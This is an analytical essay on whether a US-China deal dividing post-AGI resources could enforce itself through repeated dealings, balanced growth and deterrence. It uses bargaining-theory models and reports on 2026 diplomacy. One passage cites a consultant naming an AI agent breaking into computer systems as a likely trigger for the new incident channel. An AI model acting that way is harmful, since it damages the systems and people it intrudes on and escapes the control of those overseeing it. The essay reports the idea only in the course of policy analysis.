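# Enforcing great-power agreements through repeated dealings and a maintained balance of forces

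## The proposal and the situation it addresses

A great power is a state so strong that no other state can make it obey. Great powers sign agreements with one another on trade, borders and weapons, but no court or police force can make them keep these agreements. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or military action against most countries, but the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto any such order against themselves. So an agreement between the two has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each keeps it because doing so serves its interests better than breaking it.

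In March 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, an article that deals in part with whether the United States and China could agree to divide the resources and influence that become available after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The worry behind the idea is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before. During such a period one power might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival without being stopped or punished. If neither power knows which of them that would be, both may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble between nearly everything and nearly nothing. This preference is worked out in numbers in "What each side gains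 from a deal".

An agreement between great powers is harder to enforce than to sign. Once one power becomes confident that it could take most of the resources by breaking the deal, it has a strong reason to do so. The usual penalties, a damaged reputation and economic sanctions, work on a state that still needs other states, so they do little to one that has already won.

Forethought's first remedy is to turn the deal from a single promise into an iterated game. In game theory, this is a situation in which the same parties make choices repeatedly, each party's result depends on what the others choose, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. A shopkeeper who might shortchange a tourist will usually give a weekly customer the right change. Similarly, the two powers would keep dealing with each other, and neither would collect its whole share at once. They would grow in proportion,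 roughly keeping the balance of power and resources agreed at the start. If one grew too fast, or tried to take more than its share of the future, the other would retaliate.

The article gives no schedule, but in a hypothetical case, two powers might agree to hold equal shares and let their strategic computing capacity grow by 20 percent a year. If one of them grows by 26 percent in the third year, it has defected, or breached the terms, whether it did so openly or in secret. The other side finds out and either builds the same extra six points itself or withholds some benefit the deal had promised until the excess comes down. The defector loses its small lead after some months. The design depends on keeping breaches small enough that a small response is sufficient, because a government might really carry out a small response. It therefore tries to replace one enormous temptation to defect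 with many minor ones.

If both sides always value future cooperation more than what they could gain by cheating once, cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own conduct while the other sticks to the arrangement. But a race can be an equally stable equilibrium if each power expects the other to cheat, and the proposal includes no step that moves them from the race to the deal.

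### The conditions it needs

Forethought names three requirements. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough. Growth must stay balanced, so that no single defection can be decisive. Both sides must be patient enough to care about future cooperation.

Patience here means the weight a government gives to what it will receive later. A government can be impatient for ordinary reasons that have little to do with temperament, such as an election it expects to lose. "How repetition makes a deal enforce itself" works out how much patience the arrangement needs and why that depends on the size of the temptation to break the agreement.

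Most of the difficulty comes from the requirement that no defection be decisive. The threat of retaliation deters defection only if the injured side can still do harm in the next round, as "What a decisive advantage is and why it ends the game" explains. The requirement also calls for a balance of forces, a relation between the two sides' strategic capabilities in which neither could gain a decisive advantage by attacking or by racing ahead. Proportional growth does not guarantee this balance, because two powers with identical arsenals may each be able to win by striking first, which would leave both nervous despite being equal. Forethought accepts that whether proportional growth is enough depends on whether the technologies of the day favour attack or defence. "What must be balanced as both sides grow" covers which quantities the two sides would have to hold level.

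Observation has to be quick enough as well as good enough. Finding the 26 percent after one year is useful, but finding it after ten may not be. "Detecting a violation in time to answer it" examines this condition. The speed of growth also matters, though Forethought does not list it separately. The faster both sides grow, the larger the lead a cheating side can build between inspections. An intelligence explosion is by definition a time of very fast growth, so the deal would be hardest to enforce in the very period for which the two powers had made it. "Keeping the balance when growth accelerates" covers this problem.

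Forethought likens the arrangement to SALT and START, the agreements by which Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals and checked on each other with satellites and, later, inspectors. The comparison is encouraging up to a point, and "What past agreements on force levels show" examines its limits. Missile silos are relatively easy to monitor because they are large and don't move. But Forethought concedes that balanced growth under mutual deterrence "could be too fragile", because the technologies one side would need to break away might be fairly easy to amass in secret, and so hard to monitor. If the powers struck the deal early in an intelligence explosion, they would also be relying on monitoring and enforcement methods that nobody had tried at that scale.

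Even so, the author is "more hopeful than not" that such a deal is possible, while calling it the least tractable of the early deals the article considers. Part of the hope rests on combining repeated dealings with renegotiation in stages, AI systems that bind their own builders, and a jointly built enforcer (see "Other ways to enforce the same deal"). The author also argues for early deals more generally, on the grounds that the parties can accept some chance that a deal falls apart, especially if they have a fairly robust way to recover what they staked. That is reasonable for an insurance contract between two people, but it fits the great-power case badly, because a power that loses to a successful breakout (a defection meant to reach a decisive advantage before the other side can respond) has no way to get its stake back.

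### How it differs from its neighbours

Two great powers that make this deal on AI remain rivals, though people who hear that they are "cooperating" tend to picture an alliance. Allies promise to help each other, usually against somebody else, and each is glad when the other grows stronger. Under this deal, each power still regards the other's strength as the main danger it faces. Yet the deal works only if both stay strong, because the injured party must itself punish any violation.

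The proposal is much closer to arms control in the narrower sense, where states keep their forces but cap them, than to disarmament, which cuts or abolishes weapons. If the United States and China gave up every means of hurting each other, they would also give up the only means either has of enforcing the bargain, and whichever rearmed first would meet no resistance.

A pause would have both sides stop developing some technology, or stop at a set level. Under balanced growth, the two powers fix the relation between their capabilities but let the capabilities themselves grow, in principle without limit. That makes the deal more acceptable to governments that want the benefits of growth. It also makes the deal harder to police, because deciding whether a permitted activity is running a few percent too fast is harder than detecting an activity that is banned outright.

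An agreement is hardest to distinguish from a stand-off that nobody agreed to. Two rivals may deter each other for decades without having promised anything, and from outside this can look like a working agreement. Parties to an actual agreement have settled on a division, so they know what growth counts as too much, and each can tell a measured punishment from the start of an attack. In a stand-off, each side decides for itself what is excessive and has to guess how the other will interpret its response. A stand-off also leaves the spoils to whoever eventually gets ahead, while an agreement covers them in advance.

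### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have made no agreement of this kind, but they began to talk about AI in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to open a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held a first exchange in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

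Later that month President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the White House announced two results on AI: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet next by November, and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two sides are negotiating about machines that outthink people. The Chinese release, carried in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two items but calls the first an AI dialogue. It adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

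The channel's purpose remains vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what a notification would contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American public broadcaster, in October that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. He said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told VOA the same month that he suspected the September results were already close to the most the relationship could bear.

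Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Dialogue would include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The meeting produced less than that. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition for supremacy and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

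According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details on what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump had told the summit that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. Press accounts of Shenzhen describe no separate session of the Dialogue and give no opening date for the incident channel.

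Writing in War on the Rocks in November, before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that the dialogue and channel agreed in September would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they come with no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them talk in a crisis, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. States can drop such measures easily, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document. Lonergan sees little appetite for anything stronger, given that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 and AI has so many civilian uses that cheating would be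 hard to detect. Nothing that came out of Shenzhen changes this assessment, because a rule that a human must take part in military decisions does not limit how much computing power or how many weapons either side may have.

The talks could still help a later deal a little. Lonergan notes that when rivals have built up shared expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can serve as early warning, and a working channel would give an injured party somewhere to complain before it retaliated. The two governments already punish each other in rounds over trade. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a suspended Chinese ban on mineral exports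 and a trade truce that runs out on 10 January. The two powers therefore have repeated dealings and the means to retaliate, but they have no agreed ratio to return to.

The United States and China may not want the same balance of power. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that Washington sought "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But he also said it insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. Forethought's scheme does not require equal shares, so a balance that tilts somewhat towards the United States could in principle satisfy it. Beijing would still have to accept the tilt and be sure that it would not grow into a decisive advantage.

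## What each side gains from a deal

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and face a race that one of them is bound to win. The winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, and each government puts its own chance of winning at 50 percent. On average, the race would bring each side about 5,000 units, the same as an even split, so a deal seems at first to offer neither side a gain.

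Forethought assumes that each extra unit of resources is worth less to a side than the last, which is why both can gain from a deal. It sets the value of r units at log₁₀(r), so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This makes 10,000 units worth 4 and a single unit worth 0. The race is an even gamble between the two, so it is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each side would therefore swap the race for any guaranteed amount above 100 units. Their minimums add up to 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over.

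If one side wins with probability p, its minimum is 10⁴ᵖ units and the other side's is 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both minimums.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's minimum | Weaker side's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

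At 99 percent, the stronger side wants at least 91 percent of everything, and the weaker side would accept slightly more than the one unit it expects to end up with. A deal that both prefer still exists, but its terms are close to surrender for the weaker side.

### Why the surplus should shrink with time

Forethought expects the surplus from a deal to shrink over time, even if nobody knows which side new information will favour. If both governments reason well from the same information, today's odds already reflect everything they expect to learn, so neither can expect the odds to move in its favour. But the odds will still move, and a move towards certainty reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards even odds increases it.

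Suppose one side has an 80 percent chance, which gives a surplus of 8,409 units. Next year's news is equally likely to lower that chance to 70 percent or raise it to 90 percent. The surplus would be 9,353 units at 70 percent and 6,016 at 90 percent, for an average of 7,685, which is 724 units less than today.

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose each side always gets its minimum plus half the surplus. A deal now would give the leader 5,789 units, while a deal next year would give it either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148. The trailing side can solve this by offering the leader 6,148 today. The leader then gets the average without the risk, and the trailing side is guaranteed 3,852 units instead of a gamble with the same average. Forethought argues more generally that the trailing side can always offer the leader enough to make it sign early.

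But delay does serious harm only if one side wins the race before the talks finish. The 10,000 units would all still be there next year, and a later deal could share them out in full. Waiting does make the terms uncertain, which risk-averse parties dislike.

### Risk aversion and the damage a race would do

Without the logarithm, the surplus disappears. If a government values the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first, an even chance in the race is worth 5,000.5 units to it. The two governments' minimums then add up to 10,001 units, one more than there is to share. So there is a case for a deal only if the two powers are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average, or if the race destroys something.

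Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proved a general version of this for wars. He imagines two states bargaining over $100. Either can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 on average. Even if neither minds risk, both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If both are risk-averse, such splits exist even when fighting costs nothing.

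An AI race could do harm in several ways. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that governments would launch cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centres, or bomb its computing and power infrastructure, rather than let it build superintelligence alone. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn that racing developers would spend less on safety research and refuse to delay for testing. If the race had a 10 percent chance of ruining both sides, leaving each with 1 unit, a deal would create a surplus of about 1,000 units even between governments indifferent to risk.

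Only damage that the deal prevents counts towards the surplus. Two powers that grow in step are both building the dangerous technology, so they still face part of the accident risk. Commenting on the forum post where finm (2026) shared the article, Michael Dickens wrote that if Washington and Beijing are ever willing to cooperate on superintelligence, he would much prefer that they agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely.

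The surplus also depends on the degree of risk aversion. Elsewhere in its article, Forethought uses a milder formula, in which value grows with the square root of resources. With that formula, the surplus at even odds falls from 9,800 units to about 4,900.

Bostrom and colleagues defend the premise for individuals by arguing that most people would rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives. For states, Fearon finds it plausible because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have. He compares a leader who likes such risks to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until the state is gone, and suggests Hitler as a possible case. This reasoning is convincing where survival is at stake, but weaker for a government that feels safe and wants its ideology to spread as far as possible, because the last thousand units may count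 as much toward that goal as the first.

### When both sides expect to win

In the example, both governments also agree on the odds. In practice, each may rate its own chances highly, which scholars of war call mutual optimism. If each puts its own chance at 90 percent, they cannot both be right, but each will bargain on its own estimate. Each then values the race at 3,981 units, so both still prefer an even split of 5,000 units each. That preference disappears at about 92.5 percent, where each values the race at 5,000 units. At 95 percent, each side wants at least 6,310 units, and no division can satisfy both.

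That large margin depends on details of the example. If the loser kept the 10 units it holds today instead of falling to 1, a side that put its chance of winning at 90 percent would value the race at 5,012 units, and two such sides would narrowly refuse the even split. With the square-root formula, both would refuse it if each put its own chance above about 70 percent, as two confident governments easily could.

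Scholars dispute whether rational governments could stay so optimistic. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) uses a dice game to argue that they could not. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might want to play with a 4, until she realises that Bob won't play with less than a 4, so she can at best tie. Bob reasons the same way, so neither plays with a 4, and the same reasoning then rules out a 5. If both play only with a 6, they are certain to tie, which isn't worth the fee, so nobody plays. A government whose rival is also eager to race should likewise conclude that the rival has some reason to expect to win, and lower its estimate of its own chances.

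Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this result depends on letting either side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Their objection fits an AI race well, since one country cannot stop the race by staying out of it. They also explain how bargaining between rational states can fail when one is unsure of the other's strength. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units, fighting would cost each of them 10, and one state does not know whether its rival would win with 80 percent probability or 50. An offer of 70 units would satisfy either kind of rival and leave the first state 30. An offer of 40 would leave it 60 if the rival is weak, but a strong rival would refuse and fight, leaving the first state with an expected 10. The low offer is better on average as long as the chance of facing a strong rival is below 60 percent.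 A state that puts the chance at 55 percent would therefore rationally make the low offer and accept a 55 percent risk of war.

AI makes this kind of uncertainty hard to remove. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), Delaney points out that satellites can reveal roughly how much computing capacity a rival has, but not which algorithms it runs or how capable its unreleased models are. A government with a spy in the rival's leading laboratory would know more, but it still could not trust the rival's claims, because each side benefits from looking stronger than it is.

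### Leaders who don't share the country's interest

A deal that benefits a country may not appeal to its leader. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, measure this difference in incentives as political bias, the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a ratio of 1 faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country.

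Two equally rich countries with equal chances in a war illustrate their model. The war costs each country a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes half of the loser's. A leader with a ratio of 2 wants to fight, but a rival with an unbiased leader can buy peace for between 7.5 and 10 percent of its wealth. A leader with a ratio of 3 would require more than 13 percent, which is more than the rival would pay to avoid the war. If both leaders have a ratio of 2, no payment by either country would prevent war.

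An AI race could produce higher ratios than an ordinary war, because a ruler might personally gain power over the whole future by winning and lose only an office that was due to end soon anyway. The bias can also run the other way, since a leader who expects to be removed after a defeat has extra reason to be careful. Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, argues that hostile rhetoric from abroad makes compromise look like submission, which pushes leaders towards war for domestic political reasons. A government could thus reject a split that its own analysts recommend.

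### Whether somebody must win

Forethought also assumes that both sides believe the race will produce a winner. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is sceptical because even if an AGI found the best available gamble in a war, it would still be a gamble. Cyber operations are the most plausible exception, but no cyberattack so far has disabled an adversary's whole society. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls talk of an insurmountable advantage a self-fulfilling prophecy, because rhetoric meant to speed up Western AI development creates the competition it warns about.

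A deal can be valuable even to governments that doubt there will be a winner. Suppose both think there is an 80 percent chance of a stalemate that leaves each with 5,000 units, and a 10 percent chance of victory for each side. With logarithmic values, each would still accept a guaranteed 2,290 units instead of racing, which leaves a surplus of about 5,430. All of that surplus comes from the small risk of losing nearly everything. But a government that expects a stalemate will find it politically hard to justify inspections and limits that mainly protect against an unlikely disaster.

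### Sharing the future early

People outside the two governments also have a stake in a deal. Forethought argues that a single victorious autocrat could impose one set of values on everyone and leave nowhere to escape. If there were two systems, people could compare them, and each side could trade with the other over what it cares about most. Anyone unsure which values are right has reason to prefer two systems. Delaney, commenting on finm's post, worries more about what two surviving camps might do to each other, including war, threats and a wasteful scramble for resources in space. He would prefer one jointly built superintelligence in which each country has some influence.

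A deal between two powers is also a narrow kind of pluralism when almost 200 countries bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She is exposed to the danger of superintelligence like everyone else, so they argue that in fairness she should receive some of the benefit. The surplus is large enough to allow this. At even odds, the United States and China could take 1,000 units each, ten times their minimum, and give the other 8,000 to the rest of the world. But they could keep everything, and countries without a credible threat of their own would have little say.

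Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will sign them before they understand what they are giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and new to share markets, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders made enormous fortunes. The sellers had misjudged what they held, rather than simply being unlucky. A government dividing up the resources of space could make the same mistake on behalf of people not yet born.

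Forethought suggests several safeguards, including a clause that lets an agreed future AI model void a badly conceived deal and a cap on how much anyone may commit. Between great powers the cap looks more useful, because whichever side had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim that the old deal was unwise. A small commitment would also help a great deal. If the two powers agreed only that the winner would leave the loser a tenth of the total, each would have an even chance of ending up with 9,000 or 1,000 units. With logarithmic values, that gamble is worth 3,000 guaranteed units, thirty times as much as the unrestricted race. The case for an early guaranteed minimum is therefore considerably stronger than the case for permanently dividing everything.

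Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on finm's post, would leave even more open. He suggests agreeing on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people or AI systems to work out fair terms later. A reader of the LessWrong copy goes further, proposing that some kinds of agents might compensate the losers afterwards without having set any terms in advance. Both suggestions reduce the risk of locking in a mistake, but they rely on the winner behaving well when nobody can force it to.

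Even a deal with precise terms relies to some extent on enforcement, because the surplus measures only what the parties want when they sign. A power with even odds of winning the race that accepts 5,000 units gives up a gamble worth only 100 units to it. If it later becomes almost certain to win, racing will be worth more to it than the 5,000 units, and its earlier preference for the deal will give it no reason to comply. This is the commitment problem, a party's inability to bind itself to a promise it will later have reason to break. Powell (2006) showed that when power shifts far enough and fast enough, this problem can lead two states to war even though a peaceful bargain that both prefer is available.

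## Why promises fail when relative power shifts

Fearon's $100 example showed why some settlement is always better for both sides than a costly war. More generally, suppose a state would win with probability p, and its losses from fighting would equal a share c₁ of the prize and its rival's a share c₂. If neither side minds risk, both would rather settle than fight when the first state gets a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. If that state has a 60 percent chance of winning and each side's losses would equal 10 percent of the prize, its share could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent.

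At any given time, there are settlements that both states prefer to war, but a settlement has to last for years, and each side's odds of winning a war may change. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms now but cannot stop its own later, stronger government from demanding better ones. A declining state that foresees this may start a preventive war, attacking while its chances are still good.

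### How large a shift is too large

Suppose a declining power and a rising power dispute a prize that yields 1 unit a year forever. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning a unit next year is worth 0.9 of a unit today, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. A war would give everything to the winner but destroy a fifth of the value, leaving 8 units. The declining side would win today with probability 0.6, so war is worth 4.8 units to it and 3.2 to the rising side. The 2 units that war would destroy are the bargaining surplus.

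From next year on, the rising side will win a war with probability p. It could then get 8p by fighting, so a promise to accept less would not be credible. The declining side can therefore count on at most 10 − 8p from next year on, which is worth 9 − 7.2p today. To keep the peace this year, the rising side can give up at most this year's unit, which raises the value of peace to the declining side to at most 10 − 7.2p. Once p exceeds about 0.72, that is less than the 4.8 the declining side could get by fighting now.

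If the rising side's chance of winning a war instead stays at today's 0.4, peace can be worth as much as 7.12 units to the stronger side, and neither side has a reason to fight. Both would indefinitely accept any fixed division that gives the stronger side between 0.48 and 0.68 of each year's unit.

Now suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war will jump to 0.8 next year. It might offer the declining side the whole of this year's unit and 0.45 of every later one. That deal would be worth 5.05 units to the declining side and 4.95 to the rising side, more than either would get from a war now. But next year the rest of the deal would be worth 5.5 units to the rising side, while a war would bring it 6.4, so it would demand new terms. Because the declining side knows this, it attacks now.

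Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition for such a war:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and declining sides could secure by fighting in year t, B is the full value of the prize, and δ is the discount factor. The left-hand side measures how far power shifts in one year, and the right-hand side is the bargaining surplus. War follows when the shift exceeds the surplus. In the example, the shift is 7.2p − 3.2 and the surplus is 2, which gives the same threshold of 0.72.

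Patience lowers the threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, it moves as follows:

| Discount factor | Rising side's chance next year above which the declining side attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93% |
| 0.8 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 66% |

Patience makes a government less likely to cheat for a small gain, but it also gives that government more reason to attack a rival that is about to overtake it. A patient government considers all the later years in which it will have to accept worse terms, whereas one that cares little about the future will take what it is offered this year. This complicates Forethought's proposal, which relies on patient governments.

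### What the declining side fears

Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an attack later. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, nobody in Washington expected an invasion of the United States. The worry, on his account, was that Iraq would become an oil power with great leverage over the United States, which depended on oil.

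The argument also doesn't depend on any misunderstanding. In the example, both sides know the odds, know each other's aims and would like to avoid the losses of war. Better intelligence and franker talks can help with the mutual optimism described in the previous section, but they do nothing about this problem. They may even make it worse by showing the declining side exactly how much power it is about to lose.

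Germany in 1914 is the standard case. Its leaders saw Russian military power growing quickly and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, threatening the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would have pursued one. This fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

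The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But many shifts in power do not lead to preventive war. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, compared twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and attributed the difference to the declining state's military strategy. War is likely if that state plans to win by manoeuvre, while the shift passes peacefully if its only option is attrition. This fits Powell's condition fairly well, because a long war of attrition tends to destroy more, so avoiding it leaves a larger surplus to bargain over.

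Regime type may matter too. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, found that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies have instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces. The claim that democracies never start preventive wars looks too strong, because *Putin's Preventive War*, which interprets the 2022 invasion of Ukraine by the same logic, also counts democratic Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as a preventive war. The rule might still hold for great powers. Even so, it would offer little comfort in a contest between the United States and China, because either could fall behind, and *Putin's Preventive War* also counts China's intervention in Korea in 1950 as a preventive war.

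### Shifts that build up slowly

Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist, and the war may come only after some delay. Powell's condition may not capture this danger because it compares one period with the next.

Extending the example shows why. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war climbs by 17 percentage points a year for three years, from 0.4 to 0.91, and then stays there. Each year's shift is less than half the surplus, but the rising side has to compensate its rival for the whole climb. Giving up the entire prize for three years is worth 2.71 units to the declining side, and what the rising side can credibly leave it after that is worth another 1.98 today. The total of 4.69 units is less than the 4.8 that the declining side expects from fighting at once.

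When both sides can see a large shift in power coming, war may be delayed until just before it. If they know that the rising side's chance of winning will jump from 0.4 to 0.8 in five years, neither gains by fighting today, since they can share the prize in the meantime. The declining side attacks in the last year before the jump. Several calm years are therefore weak evidence that an arrangement will survive a change that everyone expects.

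Under a deal based on balanced growth, inspectors cannot treat a year's excess as harmless just because it is small. If two governments let every minor violation stand, after some years they may have allowed a shift that neither would have tolerated all at once.

### Shifts without faster growth

Power can also shift between two sides that grow at the same rate. If attacking first improves the odds of winning, a government that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Powell shows that this has the same effect as any other adverse shift in power. In his model, a state wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its rival does. If the governments are very patient, no bargain can hold once 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, no bargain can hold when striking first rather than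 second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to make war unavoidable. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds no sign that they thought someone had to attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome. It is unclear how far this applies to new technologies, because they have no such peacetime record.

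A concession can also shift power if the thing conceded is itself a source of strength. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that he might use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then went to war. But in a later model of Fearon's, which Powell reworks, two equally patient states never fight as long as a small concession only slightly changes the odds of winning a war. The danger is a single item, such as a mountain pass, that changes those odds sharply. This supports the proposal's method of dividing gains in small instalments, provided that no instalment includes such an item.

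Finally, even a steady balance can be too expensive. States pay for deterrence every year, while winning a war would let them stop paying. Powell finds that when governments are very patient, at least one side prefers war if the two sides' forces together take up a larger share of their resources than war would destroy. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. But the United States kept paying for deterrence. Under a deal that lets both sides grow, this danger depends on the share of output spent on the balance, so a low agreed level of forces would be safer than a high one.

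### Bargaining over power itself

If a coming shift in power would provoke an attack, the rising side has a strong reason to limit the shift. In the example, a rising side whose chance of winning is heading for 0.8 faces a war worth 3.2 units to it. If it gives up enough capability to stop at 0.72, peace becomes just acceptable to its rival, and the rising side keeps 5.2 units, 2 more than it would get from the war.

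Fearon mentioned that states might avoid this problem by bargaining over military power itself, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved that this works in a simple setting. Two states bargain in two successive periods. In each period, one state proposes a division of territory, which both want for its own sake, and a division of military resources, which matter only because they determine who would win a war. The other state accepts or fights. A large enough shift in power would lead to war if the states could bargain only over territory. Because they can also bargain over military resources, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

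In the eighteenth century, the minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 came closer to balanced growth. France, West Germany and their partners placed the two industries most necessary for war under a common authority, which could monitor production and impose fines but had no physical means of enforcement. Germany's economy could grow, and its neighbours would have early warning if it began to rearm.

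Bargains that restore the balance of power may harm countries outside them. After Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, the great powers restored the balance by dividing up part of Poland.

Chadefaux adds that most restraint of this kind is invisible, because states often avoid building what would provoke their rivals. That is plausible but hard to test, since there is usually little evidence of why a weapon was never built.

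In the model, war becomes possible again when capabilities cannot be divided or transferred. A state cannot give up part of its first nuclear weapon, and surrendering the whole weapon may concede too much while keeping it may concede too little. Military skill, morale and knowledge are difficult to surrender. Chadefaux replies that knowledge wins wars only in combination with material strength, so a state can compensate by giving up more hardware. By the same reasoning, a country with better AI algorithms could accept fewer chips. But the two governments would have to agree on what the algorithms were worth, and a rival cannot easily see which ones a laboratory is using.

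Many assets, such as territory and money, are useful in peace but also a source of military power. Computing capacity, for example, can serve hospitals or weapons programmes. To limit its power, a state must therefore give up some of the benefits it wanted the power for. Chadefaux shows that war can recur in this case if the two sides value the future differently. A rising state that cares mostly about the present won't concede enough today, while a declining state that cares about the future won't settle for less. He suggests that the most dangerous pair would be an impatient, rising democracy and a patient, declining autocracy, but notes that it is hard to measure how much a government values the future.

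A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. In a three-state version of the model, the middle state may fight one neighbour because the concessions needed to satisfy that neighbour would weaken its position too much against the other. Washington would have to consider how a limit agreed with Beijing would affect its position against Moscow, and Beijing might have the same concern about India.

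Domestic politics can also block a deal. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi signed the London naval agreement in 1930, many in the Japanese army and on the political right saw it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even a leader who survives such a reaction cannot guarantee that a successor will keep to the agreed schedule.

### The regress objection

Chadefaux's result depends on the assumption that once the two states agree on their shares of military resources, those shares stay as agreed until the next period. Neither side can secretly rebuild in the meantime.

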